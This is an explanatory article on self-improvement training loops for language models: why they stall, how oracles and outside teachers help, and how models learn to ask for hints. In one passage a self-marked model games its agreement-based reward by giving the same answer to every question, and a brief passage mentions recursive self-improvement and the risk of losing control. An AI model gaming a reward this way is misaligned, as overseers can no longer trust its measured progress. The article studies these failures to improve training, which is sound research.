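# Outside Teachers and Tool-Backed Oracles for Self-Improving AI Systems That Have Stalled

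## How self-improvement loops work, and the proposal to add an outside teacher

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, which gives it most of its knowledge. Developers then train it further on narrower skills, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. This second phase has traditionally depended on people to write the questions, supply worked answers and rate the model's replies.

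A self-improvement loop replaces some or all of that human material with the model's own output. The model sets problems, answers them, or grades the answers, then trains on the result, and the improved model produces the next batch. If every training signal comes from the model itself, the loop is closed. Such loops can produce large gains within a few rounds, but they tend to stall. One suggested remedy is to add a more capable model, or a tool that can check facts or run code, to find what the system lacks and supply it.

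### Rewards, verifiers and teachers

Many of these loops use reinforcement learning from checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model doesn't need example answers, but it has to produce a good answer itself, because the method only reinforces what already appears among its attempts.

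Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% on it and a pass@8 of about 57%, so eight attempts will more often than not give the training step a correct solution to reinforce. If pass@8 is close to zero, training on that problem makes no progress.

The verifier is whatever marks the attempts. It may be a program, another model, or the model in training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for checkers with soundness guarantees, such as a proof checker, and uses "judge" for a model that gives an opinion. The broader sense is more practical because many loops have no such guarantee. The survey's main finding is that success in every branch of the field depends on how reliably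 the verifier signals what counts as "better".

An oracle is a source whose answers the training process treats as correct. Some oracles only return right or wrong, while others return content, such as a document or a full solution. A tool-backed oracle bases its answers on something like code execution, a proof checker, a document collection or a simulator, rather than on a model's opinion. A teacher is a model outside the loop that supplies diagnoses, hints, solutions or token-by-token targets for the student to imitate. A teacher is also an oracle if the training process treats its answers as correct.

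Self-play is a loop in which a task generator sets problems and a solver attempts them. The two are usually copies of one model. Self-play has long been used in games. A Go program can learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who won, regardless of how either side evaluated the game. Everyday language tasks have no such rules, so the designer of a self-play loop has to find a substitute.

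### The Tool-R0 loop, step by step

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, February 2026) applies a self-improvement loop to tool calling, the skill of turning a request like "find me a hotel in Lyon for Friday" into a structured command that other software can execute, with the right function name and the right values in the right fields. It starts from one small open model, in most experiments Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion adjustable parameters. One copy becomes the generator and another the solver, and from then on each has its own weights. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also starts two models from one base and calls them Challenger and Solver.

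The loop is very nearly closed. No example tasks enter it, but people wrote the marking rules and supply a specification. The specification names one of 32 subject areas (finance, weather, travel and so on), the number of tools on offer and the number of calls the answer should contain. Without these constraints, the generators produced repetitive, narrow tasks.

Each round begins with the generator, which takes a specification and writes a user request, a menu of tools with their parameters, and a reference answer containing the tool calls it proposes as correct. A program then checks the form of all three. The reference answer should use a tool on the menu, fill in every required field, and take its values from the wording of the request.

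The solver, whose weights stay fixed during this stage, now tries the task eight times. The share of attempts that match the reference answer, p, determines how much the generator earns for difficulty. It earns the full reward when p lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Outside that band the reward falls off along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a width of 0.12:

reward = exp(−d² / (2 × 0.12²)), where d is the distance from p to the nearer edge of the band.

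With eight attempts there are only nine possible outcomes, so it is easy to work out what the generator earns for each.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Difficulty reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 to 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.11 |

The curve alone would give 0.11 for zero successes too. Acikgoz and colleagues give zero reward instead, reasoning that a task the solver never gets right is probably ambiguous or impossible. The generator also earns a reward for realistic, coherent tasks, based on the solver's grade of each task from 1 to 5.

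The generator, now held fixed, then writes 10,000 candidate tasks. Software filters out near-duplicates, and the solver attempts each remaining task several times. A task is kept only if the solver's answers agree consistently enough with the reference. About 2,000 tasks remain, sorted from easy to hard.

The solver then trains on these tasks for 50 steps, making four attempts at each. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same task. An attempt can earn partial credit, with up to 0.2 for the tool's name, 0.3 for the field names and 0.5 for the values. One unnecessary tool call cuts the score by a fifth. The next round starts with the improved solver, which makes the generator's goal harder to meet.

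Tool-R0 never runs a real tool, such as a booking service or a database. The generator makes up the tool descriptions, and the verifier grades the solver's call by comparing it with the generator's. Tool-R0 therefore contains no tool-backed oracle, although it is about tool use. The comparison program is reliable, but the quality of its answer key is uncertain. After filtering, the key consists of pseudo-labels, which are answers treated as correct because samples from copies of the same model agree on them.

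One of the tasks that Acikgoz and colleagues use to illustrate the generator's progress has a wrong reference answer. The user wants to fly from New York to Paris in the first week of July 2023, but the reference answer books the flight for 1 June. A solver that chose a July date would lose marks. The filter may well have removed this task, but it would have kept it if the solver tended to make the same mistake.

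Together, the reward and the filter also steer training away from tasks that the solver can't already do some of the time. This is sensible for efficiency, since the solver learns little from a task it always fails. But it also means that a good task too hard for both copies is treated like a broken one, even though such tasks are where missing knowledge would show.

### What the loop gained, and where it levelled off

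Acikgoz and colleagues tested the trained solvers on five existing tool-calling benchmarks that they had not used in training. The scores below are average accuracies in percent after three rounds.

| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 15.47 | 30.57 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 24.85 | 47.84 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 43.97 | 48.50 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 36.12 | 40.47 |

Some of the printed averages differ slightly from what the five separate scores give (47.3 rather than 47.84 for the trained 1.5B model), but nearly doubling the average with no example tasks is striking either way. The team also trained the same 1.5B model on four existing datasets of between 4,000 and 210,000 examples, and the best of those runs averaged 46.06. The margin is so small that it is only weak evidence that self-made tasks are better than curated ones, but the result does show that they can be about as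 good.

Before training, most of the solver's failures were structural: it picked the wrong tool, made the wrong number of calls or invented extra arguments. Training cut these failures by nearly half. Wrong or missing values also became less common but remained the main obstacle. Acikgoz and colleagues describe the effect as eliciting latent abilities, and one of their control experiments also suggests this. When they kept the generator fixed from the start, so that it never learned to set better problems, the solver still reached a score of 41.65, achieving nearly three quarters of the full gain. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from practice at a skill the model already partly had.

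The team ran the loop for five rounds to see how long the gains would last. The smaller models improved quickly, peaked at about the third round, and then levelled off or slipped slightly. The 3B model improved more slowly and had not plateaued by the fifth round.

Their explanation is that the smaller models may have reached a "Nash-like equilibrium" near a knowledge boundary, the limit past which a system cannot improve by recombining or rehearsing what it already has. In a Nash equilibrium, no player in a game can do better by changing only their own strategy. In Tool-R0, this would mean that the generator could not set more useful problems for this solver, and the solver had nothing left to learn from this generator.

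This is an interpretation of the curves, and the project's own page describes the small models as settling near "what looks like" such an equilibrium. Showing that there is one would take another experiment, such as holding one role fixed and training the other hard to see whether it could still improve. The same flattening could come from an answer key that stops getting better, or from tasks that drift away from what the benchmarks test. The results also lack a full error analysis over repeated runs, which the team attributes to limited computing power, though it reports that preliminary repeats varied little. Still, repeated runs can erase a decline as slight as the one between the third and fifth rounds, though not a jump from 24.85 to 47.84. Plateaus in other systems, and whether knowledge is really what runs out, are separate questions.

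### The proposal

As future work, Acikgoz and colleagues suggest adding a "stronger third-party teacher" to get past the boundary. The teacher would be either a more capable language model or a tool-backed oracle, and it would diagnose persistent failures and supply the missing knowledge when progress stalls.

They did not test the proposal, and they give no rule for deciding when progress has stalled, no procedure for the diagnosis and no format for the knowledge. Other researchers have since built systems that implement parts of it.

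*Tool-R0* comes closest to testing the proposal in an experiment designed for another purpose. After each round of self-play, the team fine-tuned the solver on ToolACE, a collection of about 12,000 tool-use examples. The combination reached 48.1, well above the 44.71 from ToolACE alone but only 0.3 points above self-play alone. Adding outside examples in bulk therefore barely helped a solver already trained by self-play. However, the proposal asks the teacher to choose examples that fit the solver's weaknesses, and nobody had done that here.

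The proposal bundles together three jobs that could succeed or fail separately:

- **Detecting the stall.** This takes a measure from outside the loop. The generator's total reward reached about 0.98 by the second round and the solver's settled near 0.90, but those figures mostly describe how well the two roles fit each other. The peak in actual skill appeared on the five benchmarks.
- **Diagnosing the gap.** If the solver fails a task eight times out of eight, the task may be beyond it, or the request may be unclear, or the reference answer may be wrong, as with the June flight. Tool-R0 gives the generator no difficulty reward in any of these cases. A useful teacher would have to tell them apart, and then work out what the solver would need in order to succeed.
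- **Supplying what is missing.** The teacher might provide a fact, a hint, a complete solution or a corrected answer key. Whatever the form, the solver has to absorb it well enough to manage later without help.

The outside teacher could be a program that executes tool calls or a stronger language model. The program can very reliably detect a failed call, but its error message may show little about what the solver should study next. The stronger model can try to diagnose the problem and write the missing lesson, but it can make mistakes in both.

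### Why laboratories care

Tool-R0 is a small academic system, but the leading AI companies want to know how far the same process can go at a much larger scale. The most ambitious form is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

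Anthropic's model Claude already leads 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents this work as a way to make advanced AI cheaper and to help with safety research, including defences against dangerous systems. The company adds that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily a goal to pursue, and Anthropic warns that it might raise the risk of people losing control.

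Measurements from this month suggest that the goal is still some way off. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave 13 frontier models 45 research tasks from AI development, each with a working baseline to beat. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score. On tasks about pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns from existing text, no model averaged more than 6.2%. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so even there the loop uses a good deal of outside input. A laboratory that hopes to rely less on such input needs to know whether a stalled system requires new knowledge or only better practice with the knowledge it has.

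## Why the loop stalls, and whether the limit is one of knowledge

A self-improvement loop can stop improving for at least four reasons, and only one of them is a lack of knowledge in the ordinary sense. The tasks may be so hard that every attempt fails, which leaves the training step nothing to reinforce. The model may mark its own answers wrongly and then train on the mistakes. The task generator may keep producing essentially the same problem. Or the tasks may depend on facts that the model never learned and can't work out. All four look alike on a graph of benchmark scores, where the curve flattens or turns down, much as Tool-R0's did after about three rounds. But they need different fixes, and a teacher that supplies facts would fix only the last.

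### When every attempt fails

Tool-R0 and R-Zero both train with GRPO, which gives each attempt an "advantage" relative to the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model gets one of eight attempts right (reward 1) and the other seven wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.38 and the right one has an advantage of 2.65, which strongly reinforces it.

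If all eight attempts fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so the numerator of the formula is 0 for every attempt. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens when all eight succeed. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most existing methods provably fail to learn from questions at either extreme.

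Rare successes are not much better than none. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Only one group of eight in 13 contains a success, so the model needs around 100 attempts for each useful training step. At a success rate of 0.01%, it would need about 10,000.

Problems can also become too easy to learn from, as the model goes from solving them sometimes to solving them always. *Frontier Learning* makes this point about any fixed pool of problems. Self-play keeps up with the model by generating new tasks, though only ones of medium difficulty. On harder tasks, partial credit helps a little. Tool-R0 can still learn from eight failed attempts if some of them chose the right tool, but a mathematics problem marked only on its final answer gives no partial credit.

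### When the model marks its own work

A closed loop has no answer key, so the model has to grade its own answers. This can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, it is quicker to confirm that 89 times 97 is 8,633 than to find those two factors from 8,633. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. As long as a model can pick out good answers more reliably than it produces them, training on its picks will improve its answers, but the improvement stops when the gap closes.

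Majority voting is a simple way to use the gap. The model answers a question many times, and the training process treats the most common answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, this way. They had it answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the majority. Its score on separate competition problems peaked at about double the starting score. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as the same model trained on the true answers.

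On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, the score peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a run with the true answers kept improving. Meanwhile, the self-marked model's reward jumped because its answers now agreed almost perfectly. The model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The reward is based on agreement, so a model that answers "7" to every problem gets full marks. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping the training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. That works, but it brings an outside signal back into the loop.

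Voting can also fail less dramatically. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer will usually win the vote. Training will then reinforce it, making the right answer rarer in the next round.

R-Zero's design makes it especially exposed to this problem. Its Challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which only half of the Solver's ten answers match the majority, and its filter keeps a question only if between three and seven match. This selects questions of a useful difficulty, but they are also the ones where the majority answer is least reliable. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels fell from 79% initially to 63% after three rounds. It also reports that accuracy fell from 72% to 61% for VisPlay, a similar loop for questions about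 images.

R-Zero's gains did not last either. It added 6.49 points to the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over three rounds. When Huang and colleagues ran the loop for longer, performance fell at every model size they tried, and it fell sooner in the smaller models. The smallest, a 0.6B model, peaked in the first round, while the 4B model improved for three rounds and then declined sharply.

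Worsening labels don't seem to explain the whole decline, because the 4B model was still improving during the rounds in which the labels are supposed to have got so much worse. A model can evidently still learn something from a noisy answer key. Some loops also keep improving for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about images, was still improving in its fifth round. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, report better mathematical reasoning from questions and majority-vote answers that a model produced without outside supervision. Early gains of this kind are common, but the R-Zero results cast doubt on whether they continue.

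### What a right-or-wrong oracle adds

Running the same loop with and without a perfect marker shows how much harm bad marking does. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) makes this comparison with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Say Ann claims that Bob is a knave, and Bob claims that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had made a false claim, which is impossible. So Bob is a knave, and Ann, who said so, is a knight.

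Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and its text contains all the information a solver needs. Each extra person doubles the number of combinations, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight. Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests went up to eight.

The team used Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, where most of the researchers work. In the closed loop, the model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and then judged each answer 16 times. The team labelled an answer right or wrong if at least 60% of the verdicts agreed, and discarded the rest. They then trained the model to prefer the answers labelled right to those labelled wrong. In the oracle runs, a program marked each answer by comparing it with the known solution.

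They also tried more elaborate versions: letting the model revise its answers after written feedback from itself, repeating the loop, and moving from easy puzzles (two or three people) to harder ones (four or five). These are the results for the model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| Self-marked, one round | 40.7 |
| Self-marked, with feedback and revision | 42.2 |
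| Self-marked, three rounds | 44.1 |
| Self-marked, easy then harder puzzles | 44.8 |
| Oracle-marked, one round | 46.6 |
| Oracle-marked, easy then harder puzzles | 53.3 |

Qi and colleagues put the gap between the closed loop and the oracle at 8 to 13 points. The 13-point figure is a bit unfair because it compares one round of self-marking with two rounds of oracle marking. When both have had the same number of rounds, the gap is about 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two.

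The order of the rounds also mattered. When the model marked its own answers to the easy puzzles and the oracle marked the harder ones, accuracy reached 53.3%, the same as when the oracle marked both. With the oracle first and self-marking second, it reached 48.0% at best. In this experiment, self-marking was enough for the first stage, and the oracle helped more in the second. This mildly supports the idea of calling in outside help only when progress stalls.

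Larger models also needed less help from the oracle. The 12B model started at 47.5% and reached 52.8% using its own feedback and revisions, against 53.6% with one round of oracle marking, a difference that could be noise. The study gives no two-stage oracle result for this model, so the real gap may be larger. The 1B model rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% by marking its own work, but reached 12.5% with the oracle. It often rejected correct answers, accepting only 16 of the 50 it was given to check. The 4B model accepted 26, and 31 after a round of training.

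Three self-marked rounds raised the 4B model's pass@1 from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its pass@32, the share of problems it solves at least once in 32 attempts, only rose from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, pass@32 was 93.8% before training and 94.0% after. This pattern is called sharpening, where training makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce but doesn't add new ones.

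The oracle told the model only whether its answers were right or wrong, and never showed it a solution or a hint. Even before training, the 4B model solved 78% of the puzzles when given 32 attempts at each. It could usually produce a correct answer but was bad at recognising it. Part of what looks like a limit of knowledge is therefore a limit of judgement, which an oracle can push back without supplying any knowledge.

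It is less clear how far this carries over to other subjects. When the same team trained the 4B model on 20,000 more varied problems, many without checkable answers, its MATH500 score rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%. They suspect the model could not reliably judge open-ended reasoning, but without an answer key they couldn't separate this from other causes. They also measured pass@32 only for the self-marked models, so oracle marking may have done more than sharpen the model.

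### Whether reinforcement learning can add abilities

Even a perfect marker only selects among answers that the model writes, so some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case for this view. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning that used true answers or software tests as the marker. The models were tested on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to hundreds of attempts at each problem.

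The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The original models could also already have written the trained models' solutions, judging by the probabilities they gave those solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training concentrates a model on solutions it already had and loses some others. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, widened the range of problems that a model could solve.

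Other researchers soon took up both sides. Fang Wu and colleagues argued in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) that this kind of training may not take a model beyond the limits of its base model. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it expands what a model can solve by reasoning if it runs long enough. Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi co-authored both papers.

Much of the dispute is about what pass@k can measure. A high score is fairly good evidence that a model can produce a solution, unless lucky guesses inflate the score. In programming they rarely do, because guesses almost never pass a full set of tests. The risk is greater in mathematics. Answers to AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes. In one benchmark,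 they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 very hard questions that the original model had answered correctly.

A low pass@k score is much weaker evidence. A model that solves a problem 2.3% of the time will fail all of 128 attempts about 5% of the time. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a proof given enough attempts, so pass@k measures what a model can solve within k attempts, and no value of k reveals a true boundary.

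Averages over many problems can also mislead. Suppose training cuts the success rate on one problem from 2% to 0.2%. This barely affects pass@1, but pass@256 on that problem falls from 99% to 40%. A few losses like this can hide real gains elsewhere. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found both gains and losses. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others became unsolvable, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the original model's. Yue and colleagues' falling totals are therefore compatible with some real learning.

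It may also be wrong to treat sharpening and new ability as opposites. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve a 20-step problem less than once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. A loop that only makes a model more reliable at steps it could already do can therefore let it solve problems that were practically out of reach.

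Researchers have also looked inside the models, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, whose measured role in reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The paper presents this as evidence that training built new reasoning behaviours, but the features could have existed all along without playing a part in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors internally and found that training changed the final choice of output but not those representations. The two studies examined different things, and neither rules out the other.

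There is less disagreement about outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated attempts to find problems at or just beyond a model's reach, gave the model a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved in three model families. This fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

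### Stepping stones set by the model itself

However, a model may not need a teacher even when it fails nearly all the time. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had failed 128 times out of 128. They then used a system called SOAR to test whether a copy of the same model could write easier practice problems that would help it start improving.

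One copy of the model acts as teacher and another as student. The teacher writes sets of 64 questions with answers, and the student trains on each set for just ten steps. The student then tries a sample of the hard problems, and the teacher's reward is the improvement in the student's score. Usually the student then goes back to its previous state. If the rewards are high enough over several rounds, it keeps what it learned and the next round starts from there. The teacher never sees the hard problems and learns what helps only from the rewards.

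Training directly on the hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, gave a pass@32 of 9.6% on similar held-out problems. Adding the teacher's best questions raised this by 9.3 points, while giving the direct method four times as many attempts per problem raised it by only 2.8 points. The questions also helped with a different collection of olympiad problems, for which the teacher had not optimised them.

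Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that 63% of the teacher's useful questions made mathematical sense, but only 32.8% came with a fully correct answer. The trained teacher was also no better at the hard problems than the original model. So a model can write a helpful exercise without being able to solve either the exercise or the harder problem it leads up to. This also makes worsening labels seem a less convincing explanation for R-Zero's decline.

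The "impossible" problems weren't quite impossible, since the original model solved a few of them when Sundaram and colleagues sampled it again. SOAR is also not a closed loop, because the teacher's reward depends on known answers to the hard problems. Still, this outside help is very limited. The model got past a plateau because the reward measured whether its practice was working, without giving it any facts, hints or worked solutions.

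### Repetition and forgetting

The same study shows how tasks can become narrower. The researchers trained some teachers with the usual self-play method, rewarding them for questions of medium difficulty instead of for the student's progress. They then used the Vendi score to measure how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contained. Questions from the untrained model scored about 35, and those from the self-play teachers about 11. More of the self-play teachers' answers were correct (55%), but their students did worse, and one of the three teachers produced questions that hardly helped.

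*R-Diverse* (2026) attributes R-Zero's decline to this sort of narrowing. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but only within one batch. The Challenger can therefore return to old questions in later rounds, or set questions that look different but need the same reasoning. A train problem and a water-tank problem, for example, may both reduce to the same equation. *R-Diverse* keeps a permanent record of past questions and penalises new ones that are too similar. It compares questions by converting each one into a short program that captures how to solve it. With these changes the gains lasted for more rounds, which is decent evidence that repetition was at least part of the problem.

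A loop can also lose ground because the model forgets what it no longer practises. In a theoretical paper, Jiang (2026), in *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?*, asks how much of this a self-play loop can tolerate. The paper builds on a model by Chen and Li, also from 2026, which represents problems as points on a map with lines joining similar ones. In each round the system proposes problems near those it is working on, keeps the ones it can solve often enough, and trains on them. After training it still fails on a share ε of these problems, and it may forget anything it didn't train on. Chen and Li proved that the set of solvable problems keeps growing if new problems come from a random walk on the map and

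ε < Φ² / 2

where Φ, the conductance, measures how easily a random walk escapes from any region of the map. If the map has long, narrow corridors, Φ is small and the loop can afford very few errors.

Jiang works with a map in which corridors of L steps lead from one fork to the next, and each fork opens two new corridors. Suppose the system remembers which problem led to the current one and never goes straight back. It then crosses a corridor in L rounds. In that time a share (1 − ε)^L of the material survives, while the number of problems at the edge of the map doubles. The total grows if 2(1 − ε)^L is greater than 1, or in other words if

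ε < 1 − 2^(−1/L)

For corridors of ten steps, this allows an error of 6.7% per round. A random walk moves back and forth, taking about L² steps to cross a corridor of length L, so forgetting has much more time to cause damage, and the loop can stall at an error of 0.17%. Remembering a single previous problem lets the loop tolerate almost 40 times as much error, without any new knowledge about the problems themselves.

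Jiang shows that a similar weakness affects every rule that uses only nearby problems and their success rates, including simplified versions of R-Zero's. These worst-case results assume that the model forgets whatever would do the most harm, and the general proof needs extremely long corridors. Nobody has measured Φ for a real set of problems, so we can't use the formula to predict when R-Zero will stall. The formula does show that a loop with a completely reliable verifier can still stop growing.

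### Facts that the model never learned

In all these cases the model could, in principle, have worked out the answers from what it already had. Other gaps require information the model doesn't have. Suppose a hotel-booking service renamed a field in its software after the model's original training ended. A closed loop has only the model's existing weights, its prompts and some random sampling, and none of these contains the new name. The generator could guess the name, but the loop couldn't check whether the guess was right. A closed loop therefore can't discover arbitrary facts about the world, though it can work out the consequences of what the model has learned, which may reach very far in mathematics.

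Self-training may even cause a model to lose facts it already has. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (EACL 2026), Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues had two OLMo-2 models generate a billion tokens of ordinary text, continued their pre-training on it, and repeated this three times. They gave the models no tasks and, in the main runs, did not select for better text. The 7B model's average score over six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how the text began, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, the 7B model fell from 29.0 to 26.0 when it wrote without any opening text.

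These losses were small but appeared in every setting by the third round. Filtering the text by how predictable the model found it didn't produce a gain. When the team trained the 7B model on a billion tokens of real text instead, its average rose slightly, to 60.6, so the training procedure probably didn't cause the losses.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on "external intelligence" that people build into the process, such as well-chosen prompts, tasks and filters. This is plausible, and Tool-R0's hand-written specifications and marking rules would be good examples. But the experiment only shows that a loop without such things fails. The researchers did not add them back one at a time to see which ones matter, and "external intelligence" covers everything from a formatting rule to a complete answer key.

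## Detecting a stall and finding out what is missing

A stalled system produces plenty of failed attempts, but a failed attempt doesn't show what would have fixed it. Diagnosis has to turn these attempts into something usable, such as a question for a stronger model, a description of a recurring mistake, or a new practice problem.

### Dead ends and missing information

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tested directly whether a stuck model needs information or just more thought. They stopped models partway through problems and measured how promising their position was. A reasoning state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. To find its value, the team let the model continue from that point several times, usually eight, and counted how often it got the right answer:

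value = correct continuations / all continuations

If at least one continuation succeeds, the state is called an execution bottleneck, because the model can reach the answer by itself, but not reliably. If none succeeds, it is called a knowledge bottleneck, because more reasoning is not enough, though outside information might help.

The team tested eight open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families on 93 competition mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They cut off wrong attempts 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through and inserted one of three texts:

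- a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check."
- a hint from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, which had first solved the problem and had instructions not to give away the answer
- a hint that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written for an unrelated problem

At knowledge bottlenecks, the unrelated hint helped very little, the prompt to reconsider helped modestly, and the relevant hint helped far more. The benefit therefore came from the content of the hint, not from the interruption or the extra text.

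Knowledge bottlenecks made up a larger share of the stuck states in science than in mathematics, which makes sense because science questions depend more on specific facts. Smaller models got stuck more often and so need a teacher more, but they gained less from a relevant hint. Even the small models often expressed doubt with words like "wait" and "hmm", but they were less likely to make progress afterwards.

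"Knowledge bottleneck" is a slightly misleading name, though. Lee and colleagues chose problems that the model solved in a quarter to three quarters of its full attempts, so a state with a value of zero may be a dead end in a problem that the same model can solve from a fresh start. The hints for mathematics problems also mostly described a strategy rather than a fact. The experiment shows that outside information can get a model out of a dead end, but it doesn't show that the model never had this information.

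As with pass@k, a run of failures doesn't prove that success is impossible. To measure the effect, the team drew 64 new continuations from each of 160 states. Of the 76 states with no success in the first eight, 28 had at least one by the 64th. In those 28 states, relevant information still helped much more than a prompt to reconsider. So the distinction is useful in practice, but how a state is classified can depend on how many samples a researcher is able to draw.

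Some stubborn failures can be fixed without outside information. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, tried several fixes on 1,423 problems that small models had failed at least once. Retrying was enough for 43% of them. For another 37%, retrying failed at least half the time but a different fix did better. For the remaining 20%, none of the fixes worked. Without using a teacher, the other fixes either made the model choose words more randomly at a critical point or mixed its predictions with those of an earlier version of itself from before reasoning training.

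Islah and colleagues used the token probabilities in failed attempts, without reading the text, to partly predict which failures retrying would fix. Retrying fixed 65% of the failures in one group based on these statistics but only 40% in another. The statistics couldn't identify the best intervention for an individual problem. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) found that some failing models commit to a wrong path early, while others grow more uncertain throughout. In the early-commitment cases, including the later text made failures harder to detect.

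### Learning when to ask

Lee and colleagues then built FlyBy, which trains a small model to ask for help when it gets stuck. The small model can send a short question to one of three DeepSeek models. The cheapest one replies in at most 128 tokens, and the most expensive one in at most 1,536. These models never receive the original problem, and a filter rejects questions that copy too much of it, so the small model can't simply hand over the work.

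In one physics problem, the model calculated an implausibly small torque on an antenna. It asked how to calculate the drag on a cylinder with air flowing across it, and learned that the relevant area is the diameter times the length. It had used the area of the circular end. After correcting this, it finished the problem alone. Two of eight continuations succeeded before the question, and all eight succeeded afterwards. By the team's definition, this was an execution bottleneck, even though information fixed it.

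The training has two stages. To teach the model how to ask, the researchers started from its failed attempts at 800 problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote questions for points where the model seemed unsure. The researchers kept a case only if all four continuations without a reply to the question failed and at least three of four with the reply succeeded. 95 problems passed this test. They combined these cases with ordinary reasoning examples to make a training set of 475 examples.

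The second stage uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when a question is worth its price. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns

reward = 1 − 0.1 × cost

where cost runs from 0 for the cheapest of the attempts at that problem to 1 for the most expensive. A correct attempt therefore always earns at least 0.9, and the model gains nothing by failing cheaply. During this stage, it started asking several questions per problem, although each of the 95 rescue examples contained only one.

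The team tested FlyBy on 1,158 problems in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge. The original Qwen3-4B had solved each of them in at most 4 of 16 attempts.

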